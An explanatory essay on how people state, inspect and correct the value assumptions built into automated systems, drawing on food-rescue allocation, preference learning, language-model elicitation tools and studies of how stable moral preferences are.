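# Interactive machine learning for stating and inspecting the values an automated system assumes

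## What are value assumptions, and where do they sit in an automated system?

In interactive machine learning, a person builds a model by repeatedly seeing how it behaves, giving feedback and seeing the updated result. Early users trained image classifiers and musical instruments this way. Some researchers now use related methods to let people put their own values into systems that rank, allocate or advise. Even without this input, such systems contain value assumptions, which are choices about what matters, for whom or how much. Someone has built these choices into the data, the formula or the settings, often without writing them down.

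412 Food Rescue, for example, is a non-profit in Pittsburgh that takes calls from shops and caterers with surplus food, picks an organisation to receive it, such as a pantry or shelter, and finds a volunteer to drive it there. Suppose a grocery calls with a carload of bread. One pantry is ten minutes away, in a neighbourhood where 10% of people live below the poverty line. Another is thirty minutes away, in a neighbourhood where 40% do. The service has to decide which pantry gets the bread.

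A human dispatcher can decide case by case without saying why, but a program needs a rule. "Always the closest" gives need a weight of zero, and "always the poorest" gives the volunteer's time a weight of zero. Any rule in between has to set an exchange rate between the two. The farther pantry takes twenty more minutes to reach, and its neighbourhood is thirty percentage points poorer, so a rule that adds up the two factors will send the bread there only if it counts one point of poverty as worth more than two-thirds of a minute. That number works as a moral claim even if nobody thought of it as one. Drawing lots doesn't avoid the problem, since it treats both distance and need as irrelevant.

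These two pantries are invented, but the service does face the conflict. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, point out that donors are often in wealthier areas, so a nearest-first rule saves volunteers' time but tends to favour recipients in those areas. The people involved also disagree about which rule is fair. For *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo (2017) interviewed thirty-one people in and around the service and showed them three rules: the closest recipient, a lottery with equal chances, and a lottery with better odds for recipients in greater need. Three of the five volunteers thought the equal lottery fairest, one preferred the need-weighted lottery and one the closest recipient. None of the donors wanted the equal lottery. All five pantry clients chose the need-weighted one. These groups are tiny, and the clients all came from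 a single pantry, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each view is, but they do show that a designer can't assume everyone means the same thing by "fair".

### Where the choices enter

The exchange rate between minutes and poverty is probably the easiest value assumption to spot, because it ends up as a number. Value assumptions also sit in several other parts of the system, and the food service can illustrate all of them.

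- Features, the properties of a case that the model may take into account: Lee and colleagues left out recipients' addresses and organisation types in 2019, because these could hint at clients' race, gender or age and so bias people's answers.
- The labels or comparisons that the model learns from: a model trained on the service's past matches would learn from a record in which 20% of recipients got 70% of the donations.
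- The objective, meaning the quantity that the system tries to make as large or as small as possible: "fewest miles driven" and "fewest pantries left a month without a delivery" can send the same bread to different doors.
- The weights: two-thirds of a minute per point of poverty, in the example above.
- The decision threshold: the service's manager looked for recipients less than thirty minutes away, and in a program that cut-off would exclude a pantry at thirty-one minutes however poor its clients were.
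- The aggregation rule, which combines several people's rankings into one decision: if one person ranks three pantries a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, counting first choices gives a tie between a and b, while the Borda rule, which awards points for every position, gives b.
- The defaults, or what happens when nobody intervenes: people tend to pick from the top of a list, so the order in which software shows recipients to a busy dispatcher affects who eats.

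Some value assumptions are much harder to find afterwards than others, because a weight or threshold is recorded in a file while a property the designers never included leaves no trace. In the researchers' interviews before the 2019 work, stakeholders brought up how fast a pantry can hand out food to its clients, but this is not among the eight factors in the 2019 algorithm. The team kept the factors that people had mentioned most often and that had reliable data sources. That is a sensible way to choose, but it is also a value assumption. Someone reading the finished formula would find a weight for the poverty rate but no sign that stakeholders had mentioned the speed of distribution.

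Including a feature also involves an assumption about what it measures. One recipient organisation told Lee and colleagues that the general income level of a neighbourhood is a poor guide to the needs of people whom gentrification has forced to move. Three of the five recipient organisations declined to rank the possible signs of need. "I don't know whose hunger is more important to address," one interviewee said. A program that scores need still has to place some recipients ahead of others.

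Enough data could settle these matters only in part. The service can work out from its records how many miles a need-weighted rule would add. But Lee and colleagues argue in the 2019 paper that no optimisation can determine how many extra miles it should accept, because there is no fundamentally right balance between efficiency and fairness. Fairness has several definitions, and no system can guarantee all of them at once. Even "treat similar people similarly" requires someone to decide who counts as similar. Being explicit about one value is also not enough. Boston's software for scheduling school start times aimed to reduce racial disparities, but the city dropped it after a public backlash. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a case where policymakers and developers overlooked other things that the families and schools cared about.

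### Value sensitive design

Designers were asking such questions well before machine learning was common. Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began to develop at the University of Washington in the late 1980s and early 1990s, made human values an explicit subject of technical work. Its projects alternate between conceptual work (who has a stake, which values are involved and where they conflict), empirical study of the people concerned, and technical work on how a design supports or obstructs a value. It also widened research on human-computer interaction from direct users to indirect stakeholders, as *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) recounts. Pantry clients are indirect stakeholders in the food service. They never open its app, and the ones interviewed did not know where a donation had come from unless it was labeled, but the matching rule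 determines what is on their shelves. Manders-Huits objects that value sensitive design usually defines values as what people consider important in life, which allows a mere preference to count as a moral value. The same objection applies to most tools that collect people's preferences.

In value sensitive design, a designer usually mediates between the stakeholders and the system. When researchers tried a version of the method adapted for algorithms on Wikipedia bots, designers interpreted what the stakeholders said and then made the trade-offs themselves. Lee and colleagues object that studies of values tend to stop before people's answers reach a working algorithm.

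### The interactive loop

Interactive machine learning lets a person's feedback change what a system does more quickly and directly. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, contrasts this with a project in which machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. The specialists would compute a grouping and present it at a meeting, where the biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together or that some group was too small. The specialists would then adjust the parameters and bring a new grouping to the next meeting. The specialists found this so slow that they later wrote algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

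In interactive machine learning, the user gives an input, the model changes, and the user looks at the new output before deciding what to do next. Amershi and colleagues call these updates rapid, focused and incremental, meaning that the model responds immediately, only a particular aspect of it changes, and the change is small. This lets someone with no training in machine learning steer a model by low-effort trial and error. A specialist who collects a month of complaints and then retrains the model may use the same feedback, but so much can change between versions that the person who complained is unlikely to be able to tell what effect the complaint had. The feedback must also be deliberate, so the definition in *Power to the People* excludes a website that adapts to visitors' clicks without their knowledge.

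The same article credits Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University with introducing the term to research on human-computer interaction. Their paper *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) proposed that users should train a classifier, view its output and correct it. Ware, Frank and colleagues (2000) had already used the phrase for letting users build classifiers, in *Interactive machine learning*, a working paper from the University of Waikato. Fails and Olsen's system, Crayons, helped designers of camera-based interfaces pick out things such as a hand in a picture. The user paints a few pixels as "skin" and a few as "background", and the system then classifies every pixel in the image. In an example from Fails and Olsen's *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, the first attempt labels too much of the hand as background. The user paints more skin where it went wrong, the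 next attempt labels too much of the background as skin, and another round of painting mostly fixes it. Fails and Olsen wanted each round of training to take one to three seconds, and the whole job to take minutes, where hand-built classifiers took weeks or months.

Crayons also shows that a fast correction loop need not reveal a system's features to its users and cannot add missing ones. The prototype had about 175 features per pixel, and Fails and Olsen deliberately designed it so that users didn't have to know about them. That helps someone who wants to track a hand, but in an allocation system it would mean that people correct decisions without learning what the decisions can depend on. The Crayons features also could not distinguish shapes, so no amount of painting would have taught the system to tell a fist from an open palm. Likewise, if nobody records speed of distribution, a food-allocation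 model could not learn about it from corrected matches, except through some other property that correlates with it.

The stated goal of the Crayons classifier was to reflect the designer's intent as shown in concrete examples, not to predict that intent in new situations. This is reasonable when the user can look at the image and repaint it. But an allocation rule will mostly be applied to cases that no one has looked at beforehand, so its accuracy on new cases matters far more.

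The system also influences the user. Amershi and colleagues report that students using the Wekinator, a tool for training gesture-controlled musical instruments, sometimes adjusted their goals to suit what the model seemed able to learn. This is harmless for an instrument, but if people adjust their values in the same way, it is harder to say whether they have learned something or given something up.

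### Two kinds of policy, and what a tool lets people do with them

"Policy" has two easily confused senses in this field. A learned policy is the rule a trained system follows to turn a situation into a decision, and it may exist only as a large collection of numbers. A written policy is a text or a set of if-then rules that specifies how the system should behave. The manager at 412 Food Rescue told her interviewers that she considers recipients within a certain radius first, lets one with a dire need jump ahead, and tries to spread donations around. She also admitted that she might be giving too much to places that were easy to reach by phone, or where a child had smiled at her on her last visit. A written policy based on her principles would include the radius and the dire need, but a model trained on her actual matches might well learn to favor places that are easy to reach by phone too,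 or that have whatever recorded property stands in for this.

For either kind of policy, a tool may let people state values, inspect the resulting policy, or correct it, and it can offer one of these without the others. The interviews about the food service let people state what they thought was fair before there was an algorithm to inspect. A film site with "like" and "dislike" buttons lets people correct its suggestions one title at a time but may never show the rule behind them. Crayons works well for viewing and correcting results but has nowhere to enter a general principle. *WeBuildAI* combined comparisons, scores that people set directly, and example decisions.

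Someone who can only state their values can't check whether the system learned what they meant. Someone who can only inspect the system may find that it didn't, but can't correct it. If people can correct the system without seeing its whole policy, they can fix only the mistakes that happen to come up.

### Training language models on preference data

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, get part of their behaviour from preference data, which records human choices between model outputs. Developers use this data because few people could write a formula for a helpful reply, but most can read two replies and say which is better.

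Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text, and usually train it further on a modest set of prompts with answers written by people. They then have the model produce several answers to the same prompt and ask people, usually called annotators, to compare them. From these choices they train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. In the usual set-up, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

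1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the last stage the developers tune the language model to produce answers that score highly, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. The penalty is there partly because a model that chases the score alone can collapse into a few stock answers. Practitioners call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

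People give feedback throughout this kind of training, but it usually falls short of an interactive loop. Annotators compare answers and specialists retrain the model later, so an annotator may never see what a given choice changed. The biochemists who worked on the proteins were better placed to see the effects of their feedback, because they came back for the next meeting.

The value assumptions sit mostly in the comparisons and in the way training pools them. A recorded choice shows which answer someone preferred but not why; the answer might have been shorter, more polite, or true. The reward model fits whatever pattern best accounts for the choices, and if the annotators are unrepresentative of the people who will use the system, the pattern will be too. Pooling everyone's choices into one score per answer is also an aggregation rule, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. Suppose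 half the annotators prefer a frank answer and half a tactful one. The best fit gives both answers the same score, just as it would if every annotator were indifferent between them.

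## How can a person state values in a form a machine can use?

A person can say in a sentence that a food service should give more consideration to poverty, but a program that ranks pantries needs that value in a form it can calculate with. People can supply this by setting weights or rules themselves, choosing between pairs of options, answering a language model's questions, or adjusting on-screen controls that software generates from their request. Each method leaves some choices to whoever designed the form, questions or controls, and the person using them may never notice those choices.

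### Weights and rules set by hand

The most direct way is to write the formula. Someone lists the features, puts each on a common scale, and gives each a number for how much it counts. The simplest utility function multiplies every feature by its weight and adds up the results:

U(x) = b·x

Here x is the list of an option's features and b is the list of weights. For example, two recipients might be described by need and distance, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Recipient A is needy and far away, at (0.8, 0.9). Recipient B is better off and close by, at (0.3, 0.2). With weights (2, −1), A's utility is 2 × 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.7 and B's is 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the food goes to A. Changing the distance weight from −1 to −2 lowers A's utility to −0.2 and B's to 0.2, so the food goes to B instead.

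Weights like these are easy to inspect. Under (2, −1), one unit of distance cancels half a unit of need, and under (2, −2) it cancels a whole unit. But their meaning depends on the scale somebody chose for distance. If a distance of 1 stands for thirty minutes, A is twenty-seven minutes away. If a designer later lets 1 stand for an hour, the same trip scores 0.45, and a weight of −2 has the same effect as −1 did before. A person who typed −2 both times would send the food to B under the old scale and to A under the new one.

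A linear formula also lets enough of one feature make up for any amount of another. It can't express "never more than thirty minutes, whatever the need", or "distance matters only if the food is perishable", unless the designer adds a feature that combines the two. People can express these conditions as if-then rules, which handle vetoes, priorities and exceptions well, but the author has to anticipate the awkward cases.

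The computer scientist Krzysztof Gajos also notes, in *Beyond Feature Relevance*, that people tend to be inconsistent when they rate outcomes numerically, unless something concrete anchors the scale. He found it much more robust to ask which of two outcomes they prefer. He was writing about ratings of outcomes, but weights are even more abstract, so they are probably no easier to provide.

### Choosing between pairs

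In a pairwise comparison the person only picks A or B, and the software works backwards to the weights that would make the choices likely. People are not perfectly consistent, so the software treats each choice as partly a matter of chance. It usually applies the same logistic rule that developers use to train reward models for chatbots, with a short list of weights in place of a large network:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))))

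Under weights (2, −1), A leads by 0.3 and the person picks A 57% of the time. Under (2, −2), A trails by 0.4 and the person picks it 40% of the time. Suppose the software initially treats the two weightings as equally likely, and the person picks A. That answer is more likely under (2, −1), so the probability of that weighting rises from 50% to 59%. Further answers update the probabilities again, until weights that fit the person's choices have most of the probability.

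The overall size of the weights here represents how reliably the person follows their own ranking. Weights of (20, −10) rank every pair of recipients in the same order as (2, −1), but they give A a 95% chance of being picked over B. The choices alone can't show whether somebody answers carelessly or finds the two options nearly equal.

As in chatbot training, a choice alone doesn't show the reason for it. Gajos asked people to choose between digital cameras and explain why. Some gave a threshold, such as a minimum resolution. Others described a trade-off (one would give up AA batteries for a $250 difference in price) or a hypothetical, such as preferring the other camera if it cost the same. One person liked a touch screen, which was in the written description but not among the recorded features. When Gajos added the explanations to the training data, thresholds, hypotheticals, stated preferences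 and combinations of features each improved predictions modestly but consistently, and each helped more than marking which features were relevant. This was a pilot with a learning method he considered weak, so the size of the gain doesn't mean much.

Whoever writes the comparisons decides what can differ between the options. *WeBuildAI*, for instance, fixed the features of a food recipient before participants compared any recipients. The interviewers in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of who should receive a donated kidney, gave participants more say. They first asked an open question about which facts about a patient should count, then went through a list of further features one by one. For one of the three comparisons, a script took two features that the participant considered relevant and created two patients who differed only in those features,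 with one feature favouring each patient. But the researchers wrote the list of further features, and the other two comparisons were the same for everybody.

### Picking the next question

Some comparisons are much more useful than others. In active query selection, the software asks the question whose answer should, on average, most reduce the uncertainty about the weights. This reduction is usually measured in bits. Learning for certain which of two equally likely weightings is right provides one bit.

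For a question with two answers, where p is the chance of picking A, the uncertainty about the answer is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the expected gain from asking is H(average p) − average H(p). The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is while the weights are unknown. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be if somebody told us the weights. Only the difference can teach us anything about them.

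For recipients A and B, the two weightings give chances of 57% and 40%. These average about 49%, so the first term is almost exactly 1. But the answer would be almost as uncertain if the weights were known, since H is 0.984 under one weighting and 0.972 under the other, or 0.978 on average. The question therefore yields about 0.02 bits, although a rule of asking whatever you are least sure about would rate it very highly.

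Suppose there were a pair for which one weighting gave A a 90% chance and the other gave it 10%. The average is 50%, so the first term is again 1, but the second is only 0.47. The gain is 0.53 bits, about 24 times as much as before, and one answer would raise the probability of the weighting it favours from 50% to 90%.

No such pair exists for these two weightings if both features run from 0 to 1. The best available question compares a recipient at (0.75, 1) with one at (0, 0). The chance of choosing the first is 62% under one weighting and 38% under the other, so the answer yields only 0.04 bits. The gain is this small because the person is assumed to answer inconsistently. If the candidate weightings were (20, −10) and (20, −20), the chances for the original question about A and B would be 95% and 2%, and the answer would yield about 0.8 bits. A designer's guess at how reliably people answer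 therefore affects which questions people are asked.

Query selection also takes the features and the formula as given. If someone has a thirty-minute cut-off, a procedure with well-chosen questions will produce the linear weights that most closely imitate it, but won't reveal that the formula was wrong. Gajos encountered a similar limit with Arnauld, a system that learned people's preferences about software interfaces. Once its questions stopped bringing rapid improvement, he and his colleagues let people direct the learning by criticising examples.

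An experiment with lotteries shows how much the choice of question can matter. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of thirteen pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The same people later made thirteen new choices. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, predicted 74% of these from the earlier choices, 71% from the written instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions if the questions were difficult. Two choices on easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better, raised accuracy only to 68%, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

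A conventional economic formula for risk aversion, fitted to the same thirteen choices with a logistic choice rule, predicted 75%, so using a large language model did not improve accuracy there. The written instructions seem to have been weak mainly because people left things out. When Claude wrote a description from each person's choices, predictions from that text reached 73%, close to the accuracy of predictions made directly from the choices. Participants also couldn't tell which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% handed their decisions to the more accurate of the two agents, which is not reliably better than chance.

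Ellis and Huang also gave models both a person's written instructions and information about their behaviour, and looked at cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49%. Whether someone's words or their behaviour should count for more is a question about values, and here the answer depended on which company's model was used.

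Lotteries are an easy case because they have few features, all shown on the screen. Two well-chosen questions may not help as much with a decision about kidneys or food.

### Questions put by a language model

A language model can ask about things nobody put on a feature list. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) proposed generative active task elicitation (GATE), a method that uses this ability and doesn't calculate weights. A model receives the topic and the conversation so far, then writes the question that should reveal most about the person. When the time is up, a model reads the whole transcript and predicts how that person would judge new cases.

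Li and colleagues tried it on three topics: which online articles someone would want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. GPT-4 questioned each person for five minutes in one of three ways, by inventing cases for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open-ended questions. Comparison groups wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. On the article topic, two more groups labelled existing articles, which the researchers had picked either at random or for variety. In total, 388 people took part, with 19 to 31 for each combination of topic and method.

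All participants then judged a set of new cases, and the researchers recorded how much probability GPT-4 had assigned to each person's actual answers. For articles and bread, all three styles of questioning did better than asking nothing. For email addresses, only questioning with invented cases clearly did. Questioning did better than the written paragraphs in six of ten settings, or seven of ten when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs every time, although the groups in the bread task were too small to rule out chance. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

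One problem with writing down preferences is that people overestimate how much they have covered. People who described their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

The model's choice of questions may affect the values a person states. For the article topic, the researchers told GPT-4 that people's interests are broad and that it should favor breadth over depth, which poorly suits someone who reads only about tennis. In one transcript about stealing bread, the model raised extreme hunger and poverty, and when the participant answered that stealing to survive isn't immoral, it moved on to the role of societal systems. In another, the participant was the first to mention damage to the shop. A conversation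 that starts from hunger could well produce a different statement of values from one that starts from the shopkeeper. Li and colleagues found no sign that people questioned by the model judged the test cases differently from people who had only written a paragraph. This is some reassurance, but only for five minutes of questions and groups of this size.

### What newer models do

GPT-4 asked questions because the researchers told it to, and current models rarely ask without such an instruction. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) tested seven models on vague requests. None asked a question more than 11% of the time, and larger models did not consistently do better. Adding one instruction that encouraged questions raised the rate for Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, from 2% to 47% on the vaguest requests. When a model doesn't ask, it guesses what the user left unstated, and the user may never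 learn that anything was missing.

Models often fail to ask the questions that would draw out a person's preferences. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models often came close to a perfect score on a summarising task when the user volunteered preferences, but did far worse when the user only answered what the model asked. In a shopping test, *Beyond expert users* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ended 37% of conversations after two turns and started searching for products. It used a fifth of its questions to confirm something shoppers had already said clearly. No model in that test explained a technical feature unprompted, so shoppers who didn't know what a specification meant had little chance to form a view about it. In *ReqElicitGym* (2026), models that interviewed users about software they wanted missed a large part of what the users had left unsaid. Reasoning step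 by step first made the models' questioning more efficient but did not reliably help them uncover more.

Some researchers now train the questioner. *TO-GATE* (2025) pairs tasks with written personas and has GPT-4 produce the ideal answer for each pair. This training makes the questioner better at drawing out what GPT-4 predicts such a person would want. Those predictions may be close enough for article recommendations, but relying on them looks risky for moral questions. Li and colleagues had found that personas played by a language model were a fair guide to how real people would respond about articles and email addresses, but not about stealing bread.

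The most discouraging result, which concerns values directly, comes from *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026). A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten core questions about their life and character and then three to five follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas in which values conflict, and GPT-5 tried to predict those answers from the transcript. It got 40.0% right, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the person and 40.7% from guessing the most common answer among the other participants. Twenty-six of the participants also all answered the same four follow-up questions. Predictions from these were about as accurate (39.4%) as predictions from the tailored questions (40.2%).

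Su and colleagues then tried to find where the information was lost. They had another model check 453 of the wrong predictions, and in 85% of them it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. People had described their fears, habits and principles in general terms that were relevant to the dilemmas but didn't settle them. Transcripts contained an explicit statement about the kind of situation in question for only 9 of 782 combinations of person and dilemma. Language models did all of this checking without human review, but a second model from a different company reached much the same conclusion.

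This contradicts the 2023 result less than it may seem to. Su and colleagues say GATE brought no significant gain in the moral domain, which is true when it is compared with written paragraphs, but it did bring a significant gain over asking nothing. Li and colleagues also questioned people about stealing bread and then tested them on stealing bread, whereas the hour-long interview covered a whole personality and the test was about particular conflicts. Most likely, a conversation helps when it deals with the decisions the system will make. Su and colleagues recommend this too, though their fixed questions were already partly about such decisions, such as a forced compromise, and brought no improvement.

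It is unclear whether people would tolerate much more questioning. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated an interview with a model as more motivating and engaging than a standard survey, but many still said they would prefer the survey next time.

### Controls generated from a request

Degrees are hard to specify in words. One person using an ordinary chatbot wanted a text cut to half its length, got one cut to a fifth, and could only add adverbs to make it longer again. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this complaint and introduces a technique called Malleable Prompting to address it. The user types a request, say for a blog post comparing two phones, and a language model turns each phrase that expresses a preference into a control. "Funny" becomes a slider, "3 paragraphs" becomes a counter, "add a table"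 becomes an on-off switch, and the aspects to compare become dropdown menus. Users can also highlight any phrase and attach a control themselves.

The slider acts on the model's choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. The software computes these probabilities with and without the word "funny" in the request, and takes the difference between their logarithms, F. It then uses

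log p(token) = log p(token without "funny") + λF

where λ is the slider's setting. At 0 the word has no effect, at 1 it has its ordinary effect, and the slider goes up to 3. The counters and menus are simpler and just change the text of the request. Clicking on a control highlights the parts of the output that it influenced.

Twelve people who use language models daily tried both this system and a plain chat window with the same model behind it. They had to reproduce target texts by prompting alone, and each target had four required properties. On average, they achieved 3.61 of the four with the controls and 3.31 without, a small but statistically significant difference. They also rated the controls higher for steering the output, for discovering new preferences (6.0 against 3.1 out of 7), for seeing which change had caused what, and above all for comparing versions (6.6 against 3.1). The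 ratings for conveying what they wanted in the first place did not differ significantly. The benefit seems to come from adjusting a preference after seeing its effect, and people used sliders for 86% of all adjustments. Because the researchers set the targets, the scores measure how well people could reach a known goal and are weaker evidence on whether the controls help anyone work out what they want.

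This system makes the assumptions a user didn't ask for unusually easy to see, because it has a button for adding them. In the researchers' example, a user asks for a three-paragraph comparison of two phones and presses a star. The system turns the request into a funny post about price and hardware, with a table, and offers battery life only as an alternative in a menu. All twelve participants valued this feature, understandably, since revising a list is less work than writing one. But it also means that the user feels in control of dimensions the model proposed.

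The language model also determines what each slider means. Turning up "professional" produces more of whatever the model associates with the word, and one participant had to push such sliders to the maximum to find out what that was. Zhang and colleagues tested style, audience, length and content, but nothing like an allocation of food. A slider marked "fair" would raise the same difficulty with much more at stake. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) describes DITTO, a prototype with twelve techniques for drawing out preferences while people learn, write or plan. In its standard form, the software decides which techniques to show instead of leaving that choice to the user.

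### From a conversation to an optimisation problem

It is also possible to start with a conversation and end with a formula. LAPPI, which Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *LAPPI*, tested on planning a day in an unfamiliar city, works like this:

1. The user describes what they like, GPT-4 suggests sights with reasons, and the user picks some.
2. The user states preferences about the day in ordinary language, such as wanting to learn history and see as much as possible.
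3. GPT-4 gives each sight a score from 0 to 10 for how well it fits, and estimates how long a visit should take.
4. Google Maps supplies the travel times, and the user enters a limit on total time.
5. A solver, which is a conventional program for finding the best combination under constraints, returns a route. The user can then revise the request and run it again.

The solver looks for the route with the highest value of

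1.0 × (sum of preference scores) − 0.1 × (visiting and travel time)

that stays within the time limit.

Twelve people each planned three trips, with twenty minutes for each. They used LAPPI with one language model, LAPPI with two models making suggestions, and their usual tools (Google Maps, web search, ChatGPT and a spreadsheet). Adding the second model made no difference to the results. With either version of LAPPI, people found planning easier and more efficient than with their usual tools, had more confidence in the plan, and thought the suggested sights matched their preferences better. They did not rate the finished plan as a significantly better reflection of their preferences, and they did not enjoy the planning more.

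LAPPI was better at arithmetic. All 24 of its routes kept to the ten-hour limit, whereas four of the twelve plans that people made with their usual tools exceeded it. Kuroki and colleagues also had GPT-4 solve the 24 problems directly, and its routes collected about 28 points on average, against 37 to 39 for LAPPI's solver. But the points are GPT-4's own guesses at what each person would like, so the higher totals show only that the solver was better at maximizing those guesses, whether or not they were right.

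The designers fixed the 1.0 and the 0.1, which they describe as a light way to break ties between similar routes. Adding up the scores is a larger assumption. Six sights that score 5 each total 30 points and three that score 9 total 27, so if both routes fit the time limit, the solver picks the six mediocre sights. In the formula, time spent at a place counts only against a route. Users can ask for longer visits, and GPT-4 may lengthen its estimates, but they can't tell the solver to value a longer visit for its own sake.

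LAPPI's users also cannot add a new kind of constraint. Kuroki and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an early lunch, which sounds like a small request but needs a type of problem that the designers did not set up. The user cannot tell which requests the system can handle. One participant wanted to know why the route had left out certain sights, but LAPPI could not provide an explanation.

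## Are stated preferences stable and complete enough to rely on?

Most of these methods treat a person's preferences as existing before the questions begin. The pairwise method, for example, treats a contradictory answer as an error to average out.

Many psychologists, most prominently Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, hold that people often construct a preference while answering, partly from what the question brings to mind. This would explain why the form of a question can change the answer. Suppose somebody has to choose between a kidney patient who has a child and would gain ten years of life, and one with no children who would gain twenty. If they choose the parent, having a child counts for more than ten years. If they are asked instead how many years the childless patient would need to gain for the two to have an equal claim, they might say fifteen, which means having a child counts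 for only five. This example is invented, but *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* cites earlier research that found differences between answers to these two types of question. If the person had not already decided how many years having a child should count for, neither answer is the true one.

### The same question, ten times

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested how settled people's preferences are by asking them some of the same questions repeatedly over two weeks. Each question described two fictional patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Participants could complete up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six comparisons appeared in every session, and in the second of the two studies they appeared twice per session. The software reordered the patients and their features to make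 the repeated comparisons harder to recognise. The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions.

When nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, individuals gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. They did so 90% of the time on the only pair that divided participants in the first study, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three that did in the second. Five of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer to any repeated question, while a few split their answers to a divisive question evenly.

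These percentages make people look more consistent than they would if the researchers had asked each question twice and compared the answers. Someone who picks patient A 86% of the time will give two different answers about 24% of the time when asked twice (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers changed. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back on fewer than 2% of the repeated questions. On the divisive pairs, they also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice (for one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds, against 9.1 for the usual answer). The number of differences between the patients explained little, since people answered one pair with 99% consistency even though the patients differed on all five features.

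The closeness of a choice explains more of the instability in people's answers. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights, used them to score both patients, and found that people changed their answers more often when the scores were close. On the divisive pairs, the correlation between the gap in scores and the stability of answers was 0.43. The study inferred difficulty from the scores and did not ask participants how hard they found each choice. It also used the repeated answers to estimate the weights, so changing answers could itself have narrowed the gap. A later study, described below, avoided this problem by estimating weights only from the other questions, and it found the same association.

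The researchers also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Some of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers to learn from, since even models of an artificial participant who always followed a fixed rule agreed only about 88% of the time. Models of different people agreed 73% to 75% of the time, so participants seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with each other. The real difference is probably larger, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, while the single-session models had much less data and were therefore noisier.

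### What reversals do to a model's accuracy

Inconsistent answers limit how well any model can predict a person. If someone gives their usual answer to a question with probability s, a model that always predicts that answer will be right with probability s, and neither more data nor a better algorithm can improve on that. On the divisive kidney pairs, this limits accuracy to between 86% and 88%.

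Over a mixture of cases, the ceiling is the average of s. If a fifth of the cases are divisive, with s at 86%, and people answer the rest 99% consistently, the ceiling is

0.2 × 0.86 + 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 96%

A model that scores 96% here might look nearly perfect even though it misses one in seven of the answers that people find hard. If researchers know only the rate r at which people change their answer when asked a second time, and the cases are all about equally hard, they can work out the ceiling from

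s = (1 + √(1 − 2r)) / 2

A reversal rate of 10% gives a ceiling of about 95%, and 24% gives 86%.

Reversals also make the training data less informative. If two patients start out equally likely to be a person's usual choice, an answer that matches that choice 86% of the time provides only 0.42 bits of information, compared with one bit from a perfectly reliable answer. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a model needs answers to close calls to learn where a person's decision switches from one patient to the other, but people are most likely to change those answers.

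The ceiling doesn't show whether the model has learned the right thing. Two people might each pick patient A in five sessions out of ten, which makes both 50% stable by the measure used in the kidney studies. One is guessing every time, so no model can predict their answers better than a coin toss. The other picks A for the first five sessions, decides that dependants shouldn't count, and picks B from then on. A model trained on the early answers will get all the later ones wrong, while one trained on the later answers will get them right.

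### Learning or noise

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger study of the same kind. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions each. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Models of the same person also agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but it suggests that some of the change was more than momentary wavering.

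People with relatively stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, and to give more weight to the feature that already mattered most to them. Another group, whose repeated answers and fitted models for each session were both unstable, kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each one. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable one. In three of four tests, models trained on one session also became less accurate on the unstable group's later answers.

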